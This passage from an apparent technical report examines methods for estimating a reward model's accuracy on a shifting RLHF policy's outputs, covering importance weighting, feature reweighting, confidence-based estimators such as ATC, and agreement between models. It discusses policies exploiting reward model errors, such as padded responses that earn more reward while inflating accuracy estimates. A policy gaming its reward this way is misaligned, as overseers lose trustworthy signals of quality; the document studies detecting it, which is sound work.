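Uneven weights waste data. If one pair in 1,000 carries half of the total weight, the estimate depends mostly on whether the reward model got that pair right. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, define it as the number of samples drawn directly from the new distribution that would give an estimate with the same variance. The usual approximation, which dates from 1992, is

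effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

In the two-kinds example this comes to 279, so the 1,000 old pairs are about as informative as 279 new labels. The standard error of the 58% estimate is about 3 percentage points.

Weights on individual pairs are far more uneven. The logarithm of a response's probability ratio is a sum of one term per token, so the logarithm of a pair's weight may be roughly normal. Let its variance over the old pairs be s². The effective sample size then follows in four steps:

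1. Importance weights average 1 over the old distribution, which forces the mean of the log-weight to be −s²/2.
2. The KL divergence D between the new and old distributions of pairs is the average of w log w over old pairs, which equals s²/2.
3. The average of w² is exp(s²), or e^(2D).
4. The usable fraction of the sample is 1 divided by the average of w², which is e^(−2D).

Because a pair contains two independent responses, D is twice the KL divergence of a single response. The language-model experiments in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* used 278,496 labeled pairs, a large set for human labeling. The table applies the formula to that set and to the running example's 1,000 pairs.

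| KL divergence per response | Usable fraction | Effective pairs out of 278,496 | Effective pairs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 nats | 37% | 102,000 | 368 |
| 0.5 nats | 14% | 37,700 | 135 |
| 1 nat | 1.8% | 5,100 | 18 |
| 2 nats | 0.03% | 93 | under 1 |
| 3 nats | 0.0006% | 2 | under 1 |

With 18 effective pairs, the standard error is more than 10 points, so the estimate can barely distinguish 78% accuracy from 58%. At 2 nats, the low end for Stiennon and colleagues' trained policies, a team would need about 150,000 labeled pairs to get 50 effective ones. At 6 nats, it would need more than a trillion.

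The average squared weight also appears in a bound from *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. For scores between 0 and 1, the gap between a policy's average learned reward and its average true reward is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, times the square root of the average squared weight per response. If the weights are log-normal, that square root equals e to the power of the KL divergence per response. At 2.3 nats, a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 then has a bound of about 1, which is the largest gap possible. If the source of prompts changes, the bound is multiplied by another factor.

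These figures assume that the weights are log-normal, which can be too pessimistic. For best-of-n sampling, the average squared weight per response is exactly n²/(2n − 1) if no two scores tie. With n = 16, the KL divergence is 1.8 nats, and 278,496 pairs are worth about 4,100 effective pairs, while the log-normal formula gives only 180. The effective number still collapses as n grows, falling to about one pair at n = 1,000.

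Variance can also be the wrong basis for choosing a sample size. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that a sample of roughly e^D, where D is the KL divergence, is necessary and sufficient for a good estimate, and that variance-based calculations often give a much larger number. At 3 nats per response, D is 6 for a pair, so the requirement is about 400 pairs instead of 163,000. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) includes a case in which the variance is infinite but the KL divergence is finite, so a finite sample can still be enough. The two calculations differ because a few enormous weights dominate the variance, but most samples don't contain them.

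The rule holds only up to a factor that depends on how widely the log-weights vary. At 3 nats per response, their standard deviation is about 3.5, so a shift of one standard deviation changes the required sample size by a factor of about 32. An estimate from 278,496 pairs might be usable, but the theorem's explicit error bound is too loose to guarantee that.

With far fewer samples than the e^D threshold, the estimator can fail without any sign of trouble. An example constructed by Chatterjee and Diaconis translates directly to a reward model that ranks pairs correctly if their weight is below some cutoff and incorrectly if it is above. Such a model is right on what the old policy usually wrote and wrong on much of what the new policy writes. With log-normal weights, 10 nats per response and 22,000 labeled pairs, its true accuracy can be 21%, while the weighted estimate is 100% with a probability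 above 99% because the sample contains none of the pairs it gets wrong.

The effective sample size may not reveal the problem either. Elvira and colleagues note that the usual approximation never falls below 1, even when the true value is zero. It also ignores what the weights are meant to estimate, so it gives the same value for a quantity they estimate well and one they estimate badly. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for weighting survey samples, includes the same formula among its diagnostics. The formula comes from a rule in survey research that assumes the weights are uncorrelated with the outcome. That assumption may not hold in RLHF, where the pairs with the largest weights are those that training favored, and some of them scored highly because of the reward model's errors.

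### Retraining the reward model with the same weights

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* used importance weights to train a better reward model, rather than to estimate how good the existing one was. According to the paper, no known earlier work had addressed reward model overoptimization with methods for adapting to distribution shift.

Their method, OCRM, works in stages. They train a reward model on labeled pairs from the starting policy and run PPO against it for 100,000 samples. Then they compute how likely the resulting policy is to produce each response in the original pairs, weight the pairs accordingly, and train a new reward model on the same labels for the next stage of PPO. In each stage, they also reset the optimizer and PPO's value function, which predicts the reward the policy will get. They measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting one.

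An 8-billion-parameter public reward model served as the gold model. It labeled the pairs and judged how often each trained policy's responses beat the dataset's reference responses.

| Task and policy | Standard training | OCRM, two stages | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summarization, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
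| Summarization, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

Standard training was PPO in every row except the 6.9-billion-parameter one, which used GRPO. The Pythia 1B summarization figures average three random seeds, and the others come from single runs. The gains didn't depend on the choice of gold model. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final judgments, the win rate for the 1-billion-parameter summarizer rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Total running time rose from 549 to 653 minutes.

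It is much less clear that importance weighting produced these gains. To control the variance, the researchers raised every weight to the power 0.001. If the new policy is a million times more likely than the old one to produce a pair, that pair then counts only 1.4% more than one whose probability hasn't changed. They describe this as roughly the geometric mean of the per-token ratios, but a true geometric mean over their 106-token chat responses would need an exponent of about 0.009. Larger exponents didn't help consistently. In single runs without other adjustments, the win rate was 74.3% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO.

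An ablation, which tests parts of a method separately, suggests that most of the gain comes from moving the reference point of the KL penalty. On summarization with the 1-billion-parameter model, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Resetting the value function and optimizer gave 60.0%, while moving the KL reference and keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three, so the new KL reference alone accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The ablations don't include a run that retrains the reward model with equal weights, so the weights' contribution to the other 4.2 points is unknown.

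The researchers measured the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's outputs in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and unflattened weights. Accuracy fell as the policy moved, and retraining with importance weights restored it. For the language models, they reported win rates and gold scores instead. A team that adopted OCRM would still need another way to estimate the accuracy of each new reward model, because an estimate made with weights this flat would be almost exactly the accuracy on the old pairs.

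### What it costs to tame the weights

Flattening is one of several ways to make weights less extreme. Clipping replaces every weight above a cap with the cap. Relative weighting, which OCRM used along with flattening, compares the new policy with a mixture of the old and new ones. It turns a weight w into w / (α + (1 − α)w), which can't exceed 1/(1 − α). The table applies each method to the two-kinds example, where the true accuracy is 58%.

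| Weights | Padded-versus-plain pairs | Other pairs | Estimated accuracy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 72% | 1,000 |
| Exact | 8 | 0.63 | 58% | 279 |
| Relative, α = 0.9 | 4.71 | 0.66 | 63% | 486 |
| Flattened, exponent 0.5 | 2.83 | 0.79 | 68% | 804 |
| Clipped at 2 | 2 | 0.63 | 68% | 846 |
| Flattened, exponent 0.001 | 1.002 | 1.000 | 72% | 1,000 |

Every repair reduces the noise but pulls the estimate back toward the old accuracy of 72%. If accuracy is falling because the policy increasingly writes responses that the reward model misjudges, the repaired estimate will be too optimistic, which is bad for a safety check. More old labels won't remove this bias as long as the cap or exponent stays fixed. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* reaches a similar conclusion about the KL penalty, that clipping the log-ratios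 reduces sampling noise but leaves an error that doesn't shrink with more data.

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) adjusts the largest weights less arbitrarily. It fits a Pareto distribution, a standard model of quantities with occasional huge values, to these weights and replaces them with smoother values from the fit. The fit also produces a number that describes how heavy the tail is. A team can treat a number above 1/2 as a warning, because the weights then have infinite variance and the effective sample size is unreliable. Even with smoothing, the team can't learn how the reward model ranks pairs that the old sample doesn't contain.

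### Reweighting by a few chosen features

Most differences between two policies' responses don't affect whether the reward model ranks those responses correctly. If a policy starts writing "however" instead of "but", the probabilities of many responses change, and so do the exact weights on old labels, even if the reward model treats the two words alike. Weighting only by features that affect the reward model's accuracy avoids this unnecessary variation.

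*Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) developed this approach for classifiers. A user writes slicing functions, which are yes-or-no tests of an input, such as whether a sentence contains the word "not". The method compares how often each combination of answers occurs in the old and new data, then weights the old labeled examples so that their frequencies match the new data. It can also account for tests that are sometimes wrong or that overlap. The example with two kinds of pairs is the simplest case, with one test for whether a pair contrasts a padded response with a plain one.

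Mandoline's accuracy estimates are very close when the tests capture the whole shift. In one experiment, the share of blurry photographs rose from 1% to 30%. With blurriness as the only test, Mandoline's estimates were off by 0.16 points on average, while the unadjusted old accuracy was off by almost 2 points.

A harder experiment used eight language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The old data came from a single genre and the new data from many, and no set of tests could fully describe the change. Chen and colleagues used each model's own predictions and output uncertainty as tests. This reduced the average error from 6.2 points without adjustment to 3.6, and the largest from 15.6 to 5.9. Weighting by general text features with a standard classifier gave an average error of 5.5 points, but its largest error, 17.9 points, was worse than with no adjustment.

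Only some of these tests carry over to reward models. Testing which answer the model predicts is useless when pairs are in random order, because the two responses are interchangeable. Tests of uncertainty become tests of the size of the reward gap. Other tests must give the same result when the two responses swap places. Examples are whether the higher-scoring response is also the longer one, whether exactly one response is a refusal, and whether the prompt asks for code.

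Another of Chen and colleagues' experiments shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of tests. The new data consisted of sentence pairs with heavy word overlap, built to expose models that treat overlap as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. The estimate was off by 16.9 points with a test for overlap alone. Adding tests for negation, sentence structure and model uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points, and adding a learned classifier that separates old data from new reduced it to 0.6. But the researchers had also moved 1% of the new dataset, with its labels, into the old one. Before that, only 1.7% of the old examples with heavy overlap had the label "doesn't follow", compared with half of the new ones. The equivalent step for a reward model would be to label a few on-policy pairs and add them to the old data.

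Garg and colleagues tested a version of Mandoline that weights only by the classifier's confidence. After they recalibrated confidence on the old data, its average error was 2.3 points on Amazon reviews and 10.8 on online comments. On image categories where the new examples came from subtypes absent from training, such as new breeds, its errors were 22 to 32 points. Their own method, average thresholded confidence, did better on the same images, but its errors were still 7 to 18 points. New subtypes within a familiar category are a fair analogy for a policy that answers the same prompts in a new style.

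Chen and colleagues' error bound has terms for sampling noise and faulty tests, and a bias term that measures how much the relevant properties of the inputs change within each combination of test answers. The approach assumes, without checking, that these properties stay the same. In the running example, the estimate of 58% is right only if the reward model still ranks 34% of padded-versus-plain pairs correctly. If the new policy's padding is more persuasive than the old policy's and that figure has dropped to 20%, the true accuracy is 52%, but the weights would be the same.

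### Differences the features miss

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) analyzes this problem for text and distinguishes two sources of bias. Some relevant variables are outside the text, such as who wrote it or who labeled it. Others are in the text but are lost when a model compresses it into a list of numbers, so covariate shift can hold for the full text but fail for the compressed version.

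They study a doubly robust estimator, which uses the unlabeled new data as well as the old labels. For a reward model, the team would train a second model on old pairs to predict whether the reward model is right, then average these predictions over the new pairs. It would then add a correction, the weighted average of the second model's mistakes on old pairs that it didn't train on. With enough data, the estimate is accurate if either the weights or the second model's predictions are accurate. Both can be wrong if a relevant variable is missing from the features.

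Lin and colleagues bound the resulting bias by a product of five quantities, ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν:

- σ is the typical size of the second model's errors on old pairs.
- ν is the square root of the average squared weight.
- C_Y² is the share of the second model's squared error that the omitted variables would explain.
- C_D² is the proportion by which the omitted variables would raise the average squared weight.
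- ρ measures how closely the two omissions are related, and is at most 1.

The team can compute σ and ν from its data but has to guess the other three. In the two-kinds example, σ is about 0.44 and ν about 1.9. If omitted variables would explain 10% of the remaining error and raise the average squared weight by 10%, the bias could be up to 8 points in either direction. The estimate of 58% then becomes a range from 50% to 66%.

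Even 10% may be too generous an assumption about the weights. At 1 nat per response, the log-normal formula gives an average squared weight of about 55 for exact weights on individual pairs, compared with 3.6 for the two kinds of pairs. If all of that difference were relevant to the reward model's errors, the bound would be close to 100 points. Most of it is probably harmless changes in wording, which would make ρ small, but the team can't check this without new labels.

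Lin and colleagues tested such estimates by using GPT-4.1's results on MATH, a set of competition problems, to estimate its performance on MATH-Perturb, which contains altered versions of these problems. Some alterations are superficial, and others change the logic of the problem. The doubly robust estimate was too high in both cases, and by more when the logic had changed.

The weights also depend on the features. When the researchers used features from older language models such as BERT, the average squared weight for the problems with altered logic was close to 1, which means those features barely distinguished the altered problems from the originals. If a team's features barely reflect a change in its policy's responses, the team will get nearly equal weights, a large effective sample and an estimate close to the old 72%.

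## Estimating accuracy from the size of the reward gap

A reward model's ranking of a pair is usually more reliable when the reward gap between the two responses is large. A team can compare the gaps on its old and new pairs to infer how accuracy has changed. This requires no probabilities from the policy and no choice of features, and it takes almost no extra computation once the reward model has scored the pairs. Researchers developed the main estimators of this type for image and text classifiers, using the probability that a classifier gives its chosen class.

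### Three estimators

The simplest estimator, average confidence, is the mean of the reward model's confidence c over the new pairs, and it uses no labels. Suppose the mean confidence in the running example was 0.78 on the old pairs and is 0.84 on the new ones. The estimated accuracy on the new pairs is then 84%.

The old pairs already give a reason to doubt that figure. The reward model was right on 72% of them, so it was overconfident by 6 points before the policy changed. Difference of confidences, which Guillory and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses only the change in confidence:

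estimated accuracy = old accuracy + (new mean confidence − old mean confidence)

This gives 72 + 84 − 78 = 78%.

Garg and colleagues proposed a third estimator, average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts pairs instead of averaging over them:

1. Measure the reward model's error rate on the old labeled pairs, which is 28% in the running example.
2. Choose a threshold such that 28% of the old pairs have a confidence below it.
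3. Report the share of new pairs above the threshold as the estimated accuracy.

If 210 of the 1,000 new pairs fall below the threshold, compared with 280 of the old ones, the estimated accuracy is 79%, with a sampling error of about 2 points.

If the true accuracy is 78%, the difference of confidences estimate is exactly right and the ATC estimate is off by one point. If the true accuracy is 58%, both estimates are off by at least 20 points, and both methods predict an improvement when accuracy has fallen by 14 points.

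### What must hold for the estimates to be right

Average confidence is right when the reward model's mean confidence on the new pairs equals its accuracy on them. The model doesn't have to be calibrated at every level of confidence, because overconfidence on some pairs can offset underconfidence on others. Difference of confidences is right when the model is overconfident by the same number of points on the new pairs as on the old ones, which is 6 points in the running example. If the true accuracy on the new pairs were 58%, the model would be overconfident on them by 26 points.

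ATC counts every pair above the threshold as right and every pair below it as wrong. It makes mistakes in both directions, but they cancel on the old pairs. Suppose the reward model is right on 140 of the 280 old pairs below the threshold, which is no better than guessing. It is then wrong on the other 140, and since it made 280 errors in total, the remaining 140 must be above the threshold. ATC's accuracy estimate for the new pairs is correct if there are again as many wrong rankings above the threshold as right ones below it.

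ATC's estimate matches the true accuracy if training changes only the mix of easy and hard pairs. Suppose 440 of 1,000 old pairs are easy and 560 are hard. The reward model is always right on the easy pairs, which all have gaps above the threshold. It is right half the time on the hard pairs, half of which have gaps below the threshold. If only 420 of 1,000 new pairs are hard, the reward model makes 210 errors and 210 pairs fall below the threshold, so ATC's estimate of 79% is correct.

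ATC's estimate doesn't match the true accuracy if the reward model's accuracy on each side of the threshold stays the same. The model was right on 50% of the old pairs below the threshold and 81% of those above. With 210 new pairs below and 790 above, those rates give an accuracy of 74%, a rise of 2 points, while ATC's estimate rises by 7. ATC counts one more correct ranking for each pair that moves above the threshold, but the chance that the ranking is correct rises by only about 0.31.

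This exaggeration is worse for preference pairs than for tasks with many classes. A classifier with low confidence about which of 1,000 objects a photograph shows may be wrong almost every time, but a reward model with low confidence still picks the better of two responses about half the time. The difference in accuracy between the two sides of the threshold is therefore normally less than 50 points, so if those accuracies stay fixed, the change ATC estimates is at least twice the true change.

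Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in a case much like the one with easy and hard pairs. Their classifier uses one feature that always indicates the correct label and another that usually does. It makes errors only where the features conflict, and its confidence tends to be lower there because they favor opposite labels. If only the share of conflicts changes, ATC's estimate converges to the true accuracy as the labeled sample grows. The other two estimators fail in this setting because the classifier is poorly calibrated.

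For a reward model, the two features could be the real difference in quality and a style that usually accompanies quality. The guarantee requires enough old pairs in which they conflict. If 10% of 1,000 labeled pairs are conflicts, the theorem guarantees only, with 95% probability, that the estimate is within about 23 percentage points of the true accuracy. If just 1% are conflicts, it needs about 88,000 labeled pairs to guarantee anything. ATC may do better than these bounds in practice, but they show how much it depends on old examples of such conflicts.

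According to the same paper, ATC overestimates accuracy if the reliable feature weakens, because more wrong predictions then end up above the threshold than right ones below it. For a reward model, the equivalent change is that the policy's responses differ less in real quality while the reward model's errors stay as large.

### Why temperature scaling doesn't change ATC

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct overconfidence. It divides every reward gap by the same positive number T, chosen to make the confidences fit the old labels. In the running example, if the gaps are roughly normally distributed, a T of about 1.5 lowers the old mean confidence from 78% to 72%. It also lowers the average-confidence estimate for the new pairs from 84% to about 78%, close to the difference-of-confidences estimate.

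Dividing every gap by the same number T has no effect on ATC's estimate for a reward model, because it doesn't change the order of the gaps. The same 280 old pairs still have the smallest gaps. If the threshold was a gap of 0.4 and T is 2, the new threshold is 0.2, and the same 210 new pairs fall below it. A team can therefore skip the conversion to probabilities and set the threshold on the raw gap.

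With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change ATC's estimate. The probability of the top class then depends on the scores of several others, so changing the temperature T can reverse which of two examples has the higher confidence. The estimate can also depend on whether ATC measures confidence by the top probability or by entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. With two classes, both measures rank examples in the same order.

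### Tests on image and text classifiers

In 2022 Garg and colleagues tested the estimators on a wide range of image and text datasets. They trained each classifier on old data, chose ATC's threshold on held-out old labels, and used the new labels only to measure the estimators' errors. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points after temperature scaling, averaged over four random seeds.

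| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews by new reviewers | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Online comments about particular groups (CivilComments) | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs and sketches | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Unseen subtypes, 13 image categories | 21.6 | 21.2 | 6.6 |
| Unseen subtypes, 30 image categories | 26.3 | 25.4 | 10.6 |
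| Unseen subtypes, 17 categories of living things | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Unseen subtypes, 26 categories of objects | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

For the Amazon reviews, a fine-tuned language model predicted a star rating from one to five. The reviewers were not in the training data, but the task and writing style were similar to those in training, and all three estimators did well.

CivilComments is closer to preference data because it is a text task with two classes, toxic and not toxic. The researchers made 18 test sets based on whether a comment mentioned each of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. ATC's average error of 7.1 points is therefore a rough guide to how well it estimates accuracy for separate kinds of prompt. With an error of that size, a team could still distinguish 78% accuracy from 58%, but could easily miss a 5-point drop.

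Errors were largest on unseen subtypes, the tests closest to the case where a policy has adopted a new style. ATC's average error on objects was 18.3 points, almost as large as the difference between the two possible accuracies in the running example.

A correction fitted to one type of shift helped only partly with another. Garg and colleagues fitted a straight line from difference of confidences to true accuracy, using labeled images that were corrupted or newly collected but showed familiar subtypes. On unseen subtypes of living things, the line reduced the average error from 24 points to 14, but a version of ATC without such a fit had an error of 10. On unseen subtypes of objects, the line did slightly better than ATC, but its error was 18 points. A team with labels from a few earlier checkpoints could fit a similar line, but the line might not hold for a style that appears later.

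More recent benchmarks also show that these estimators are unreliable. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 label-free scores on image classifiers, measuring how much of the variation in accuracy across test sets a linear fit to each score explains (R²). The R² for ATC averaged 0.89 over all setups but varied widely with the classifier's architecture. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, it was 0.98 for two architectures and 0.41 for ConvNeXt.

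They also used the scores to rank 45 models on Camelyon17, a medical dataset in which a classifier decides whether a tissue slide contains a tumor. The rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.11 for ATC and 0.05 for difference of confidences. Comparing ATC estimates on new outputs may therefore be an unreliable way to choose among several reward models.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports absolute errors, which are easier to apply to the running example. Its method, FRAP, combines the classifier's probabilities with those of a large pretrained vision model, then applies a threshold much as ATC does. FRAP's error averaged 6.5 points over 18 image test sets, the lowest of the methods compared, but the next best averaged 6.7, and FRAP was the most accurate on only 6 of the sets. Li, Zhao and colleagues say earlier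 methods are weak because they rely on the classifier's own outputs, and confidence stops tracking accuracy reliably when the data shifts.

### Scores that use the spread of predictions

Some estimators for image classifiers also use the mix of predicted classes. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023) observed in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* that an inaccurate classifier often assigns most images to a few classes. They arranged the classifier's probabilities in a matrix, with one row per image and one column per class, and computed its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. The norm is large when individual predictions are confident and together cover many classes.

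The nuclear norm works very well when there are many classes. On a task with 200 bird species, its average R² was 0.99, compared with 0.73 for ATC. It shows which test sets are harder, but a team still has to fit a line to labeled test sets to convert it into an accuracy.

For preference pairs, the matrix has only two columns, the probabilities that the first and second responses are better. Suppose the team enters each pair in both orders, so that the columns balance exactly. The singular values then have a simple form, and the nuclear norm, scaled to have a maximum of 1, equals

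(1 + √(mean of (2c − 1)²)) / 2

Average confidence can be written as (1 + mean of (2c − 1)) / 2, where c is the confidence on each pair. The nuclear norm replaces that mean with a root mean square. It usually also reflects the spread of predictions over classes, but that spread is constant here, so the nuclear norm contains no information beyond the sizes of the gaps. Randomly ordering the responses in each pair gives almost the same result in a large sample.

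Having only two classes doesn't cause this by itself. On Camelyon17, which also has two classes, the nuclear norm's rank correlation with accuracy was 0.77, far better than ATC's. A failing tumor classifier can label almost every slide healthy, and the nuclear norm reflects that imbalance. A reward model's predictions can't become imbalanced in this way when its pairs are in random order.

*MANO* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) introduces a score for overconfident classifiers, MaNo, that loses information for a similar reason. MaNo converts the outputs for each example to probabilities, raises them to the fourth power, and averages over all classes and examples. Xie and colleagues prove that the result depends only on a form of entropy averaged over individual predictions. With two classes and ordinary probabilities, the reward gap alone determines each prediction's entropy.

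MaNo's correction for overconfidence also means that adding 5 to every score can change its result, even though this doesn't change the reward model's preferences. When the typical gap between two responses' scores is less than about 10, the correction replaces the exponential function in the usual conversion to probabilities with 1 + z + z²/2, where z is a response's score. The usual conversion gives the first response a probability of 73% whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 6 and 5. The replacement gives it 71% for scores of 1 and 0, but 57% for scores of 6 and 5.

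Xie and colleagues also state that this family of estimators relies on few examples lying near the boundary between classes. For a reward model, the boundary is a gap of zero. Two responses sampled from the same policy often have similar scores, so on-policy pairs tend to be most concentrated near zero, contrary to this assumption.

### Near-tie errors and confident errors

The simple model used earlier for near ties shows how the estimators respond to each cause of falling accuracy. True quality and the reward model's error start with equal spreads. Confidence is calibrated on the starting policy's pairs, so average confidence and difference of confidences give the same estimate. The padded style again adds 3 to a response's score.

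| Change in the policy's responses | True accuracy | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Spread of quality halves | 65% | 71% | 69% |
| All responses equally good, or nearly so | 50% | 70% | 65% |
| Spreads of quality and error both halve | 75% | 65% | 52% |
| 29% of responses padded | 67% | 80% | 82% |
| One padded response in every pair | 56% | 88% | 92% |
| Spread of quality halves and 29% padded | 60% | 78% | 79% |

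Errors on near-ties are detectable because the reward gaps shrink. When the spread of quality halves, the ATC and average-confidence estimates both fall, but by less than the true accuracy does. When the responses are practically equal in quality and the reward model is no better than chance, ATC still estimates an accuracy of 65% and average confidence estimates 70%.

Shrinking gaps can also cause a false alarm. If a policy's responses become so similar that quality and error vary half as much as before, the reward model still ranks 75% of pairs correctly, but ATC's estimate falls to 52%. A team that responded by stopping training and buying labels would find that the reward model's accuracy had not changed.

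When the reward model is confidently wrong, the reward gaps are large, which raises the accuracy estimates. With 29% of responses padded, the reward model's accuracy has fallen by 8 points, but ATC's estimate has risen by 7. The estimates are most misleading when every pair contains one padded response, because most gaps are large and almost half of the rankings are wrong. This failure is especially harmful in reinforcement learning, because the policy gets more reward for the same responses that inflate the estimates.

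The two causes can also occur together and partly hide each other's effects. In the last row of the table, near ties lower the estimates and padding raises them by slightly more. The true accuracy is 60%, while the estimates are 78% and 79%. These figures nearly match the unfavorable case in the running example. The team's rise in mean confidence is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is doing well, because a bad habit becoming more common in the policy's outputs could produce the same figures.

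Large gaps remain useful evidence of accuracy when the team has reason to believe that only the mix of easy and hard pairs has changed, such as when a policy now solves some coding problems outright and plainly fails at others. The team can't confirm that belief from the unlabeled gaps, which is the limit Garg and colleagues proved.

### Confidence on real preference pairs

On fixed datasets, reward gaps help predict accuracy. *CAMEL* (2026) describes a reward model that gives a quick verdict on a pair and reflects further when its confidence is low. On its training examples, most errors had small margins between the two possible verdicts, and accuracy rose sharply as the margin grew. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on people's everyday conversations with chatbots. After rescaling the margins, it reports a calibration error below 3% on RM-Bench, a standard test, and accuracy that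 rose steadily with the margin.

Both results support using reward gaps to estimate accuracy on data similar to these fixed sets, but neither comes from a policy being trained against the same reward model. In the experiments by LeVine and colleagues, even light random damage to responses lowered accuracy faster than it lowered confidence.

Reward gaps are much less informative about whether people agree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) studied two datasets with multiple labels per pair and found that annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Most disagreements came from differences in taste or unclear prompts, and verbosity contributed to about two in five.

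The tested reward models were confident on many pairs that people found hard to decide. On MultiPref, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had an average confidence of 84% when annotators agreed on a winner and 76% when most called the pair a tie. When annotators preferred different responses, the models' reward gaps were generally much like those on pairs with a clear winner.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a small gap could identify the pairs with strongly divided preferences. They measured the probability that a divided pair has a smaller gap than a pair with high agreement, where 50% is chance. Ordinary reward models scored between 40% and 49%, so if anything they were slightly more confident on the divided pairs. Training on every annotator's label, instead of the majority choice, made one model less confident overall but no better at this test.

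A reward model can rank a contested pair correctly and still give it too large a gap. If three of four annotators prefer the longer answer, a reward model that chooses it agrees with the majority. But if the gap implies 95% confidence, that confidence is too high, because it should mean that 95% of people would make the same choice. A single new label on such a pair would match the reward model's choice only about 75% of the time.

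Policy training often changes the length and format of responses, and annotators often disagree about both. If a new policy produced more pairs that differ mainly in these ways, the reward model would match fewer of the labels a team might later buy, but its reward gaps might not shrink. ATC would then miss both the fall in measured accuracy and any fall in true accuracy that occurred because the reward model had learned the wrong majority preference about the new style.

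Reward models that predict a range of scores for each response do somewhat better. Zhang and colleagues trained one type to predict a mean and a variance, and another to predict how often annotators would give each rating from one to five. The two types scored between 58% and 65% in the test for divided preferences. The first type lost no ranking accuracy, and the second lost a little. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that its predicted score distributions have multiple peaks more often when annotators disagree more. A team could average the predicted agreement from such a model instead of σ of the gap. But a score of 65% still leaves many contested pairs undetected, and these tests also used fixed datasets.

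### Whether better calibration would solve the problem

These failures might reflect poorly calibrated reward models more than a flaw in the estimators. If confidence stayed calibrated as the policy changed, average confidence would match accuracy by definition. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* offers some support. Its judge had about half the calibration error, on the changing policy's answers, of a judge that used the same underlying model's ordinary output probabilities. The researchers calibrated both judges once, on 1,024 labeled answers from other models, and didn't adjust them during training.

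Calibration helps, but the judge's confidence still needs to be checked. In the same paper's experiment on harder problems, the calibrated judge's average confidence was 11 points too high. For creative writing or advice, a team would have no answer key for detecting such an error.

Recalibrating on the new outputs would address this more directly, but it normally requires new labels. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, calibrate a language model's confidence in its own answers without labels. They sample two answers to each question, record whether the answers match, and adjust the confidence to predict how often answers match. Across 36 combinations of models and datasets, this substantially improved calibration against the correct answers.

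They also show that, with this substitute, the remaining calibration error is at most the error in predicting matches plus the difference between the match rate and the true accuracy. More unlabeled questions reduce the first part, but the second could stay large if the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. For preference pairs, the closest equivalent is to check whether a second reward model ranks the two responses the same way.

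## Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

If two reward models rank a pair of responses differently, one of them must be wrong, and a team can see this without a label. The team can therefore train extra reward models on the old labels, count how often the models agree on the new pairs, and convert that count into an estimate of accuracy.

### When disagreement equals error

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data with different random seeds. The two networks in a pair disagreed on about as many test images as each got wrong, even though they might be expected to make nearly the same mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, networks with different starting weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of images. Networks trained on separate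 data had an average error of 34.1% and disagreed on 35.4%.

Jiang and colleagues explain this by the calibration of the whole group of models that different seeds would produce. For preference pairs, let q be the share of these models that prefer the first response. The group is calibrated if the first response really is better in a share q of the pairs with that value. Their proof for two classes then takes three steps:

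1. Take the pairs with q = 0.9. Two models drawn at random disagree on them with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%.
2. In 90% of these pairs the first response is better, and a random model is wrong 10% of the time. In the other 10% it is wrong 90% of the time. Its average error is also 18%.
3. For any q, both quantities equal 2q(1 − q), so over all pairs the expected disagreement equals the expected error.

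The result holds on any data where the group is calibrated, including shifted data. Jiang and colleagues tested it on PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Disagreement between pretrained networks roughly matched their error, except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

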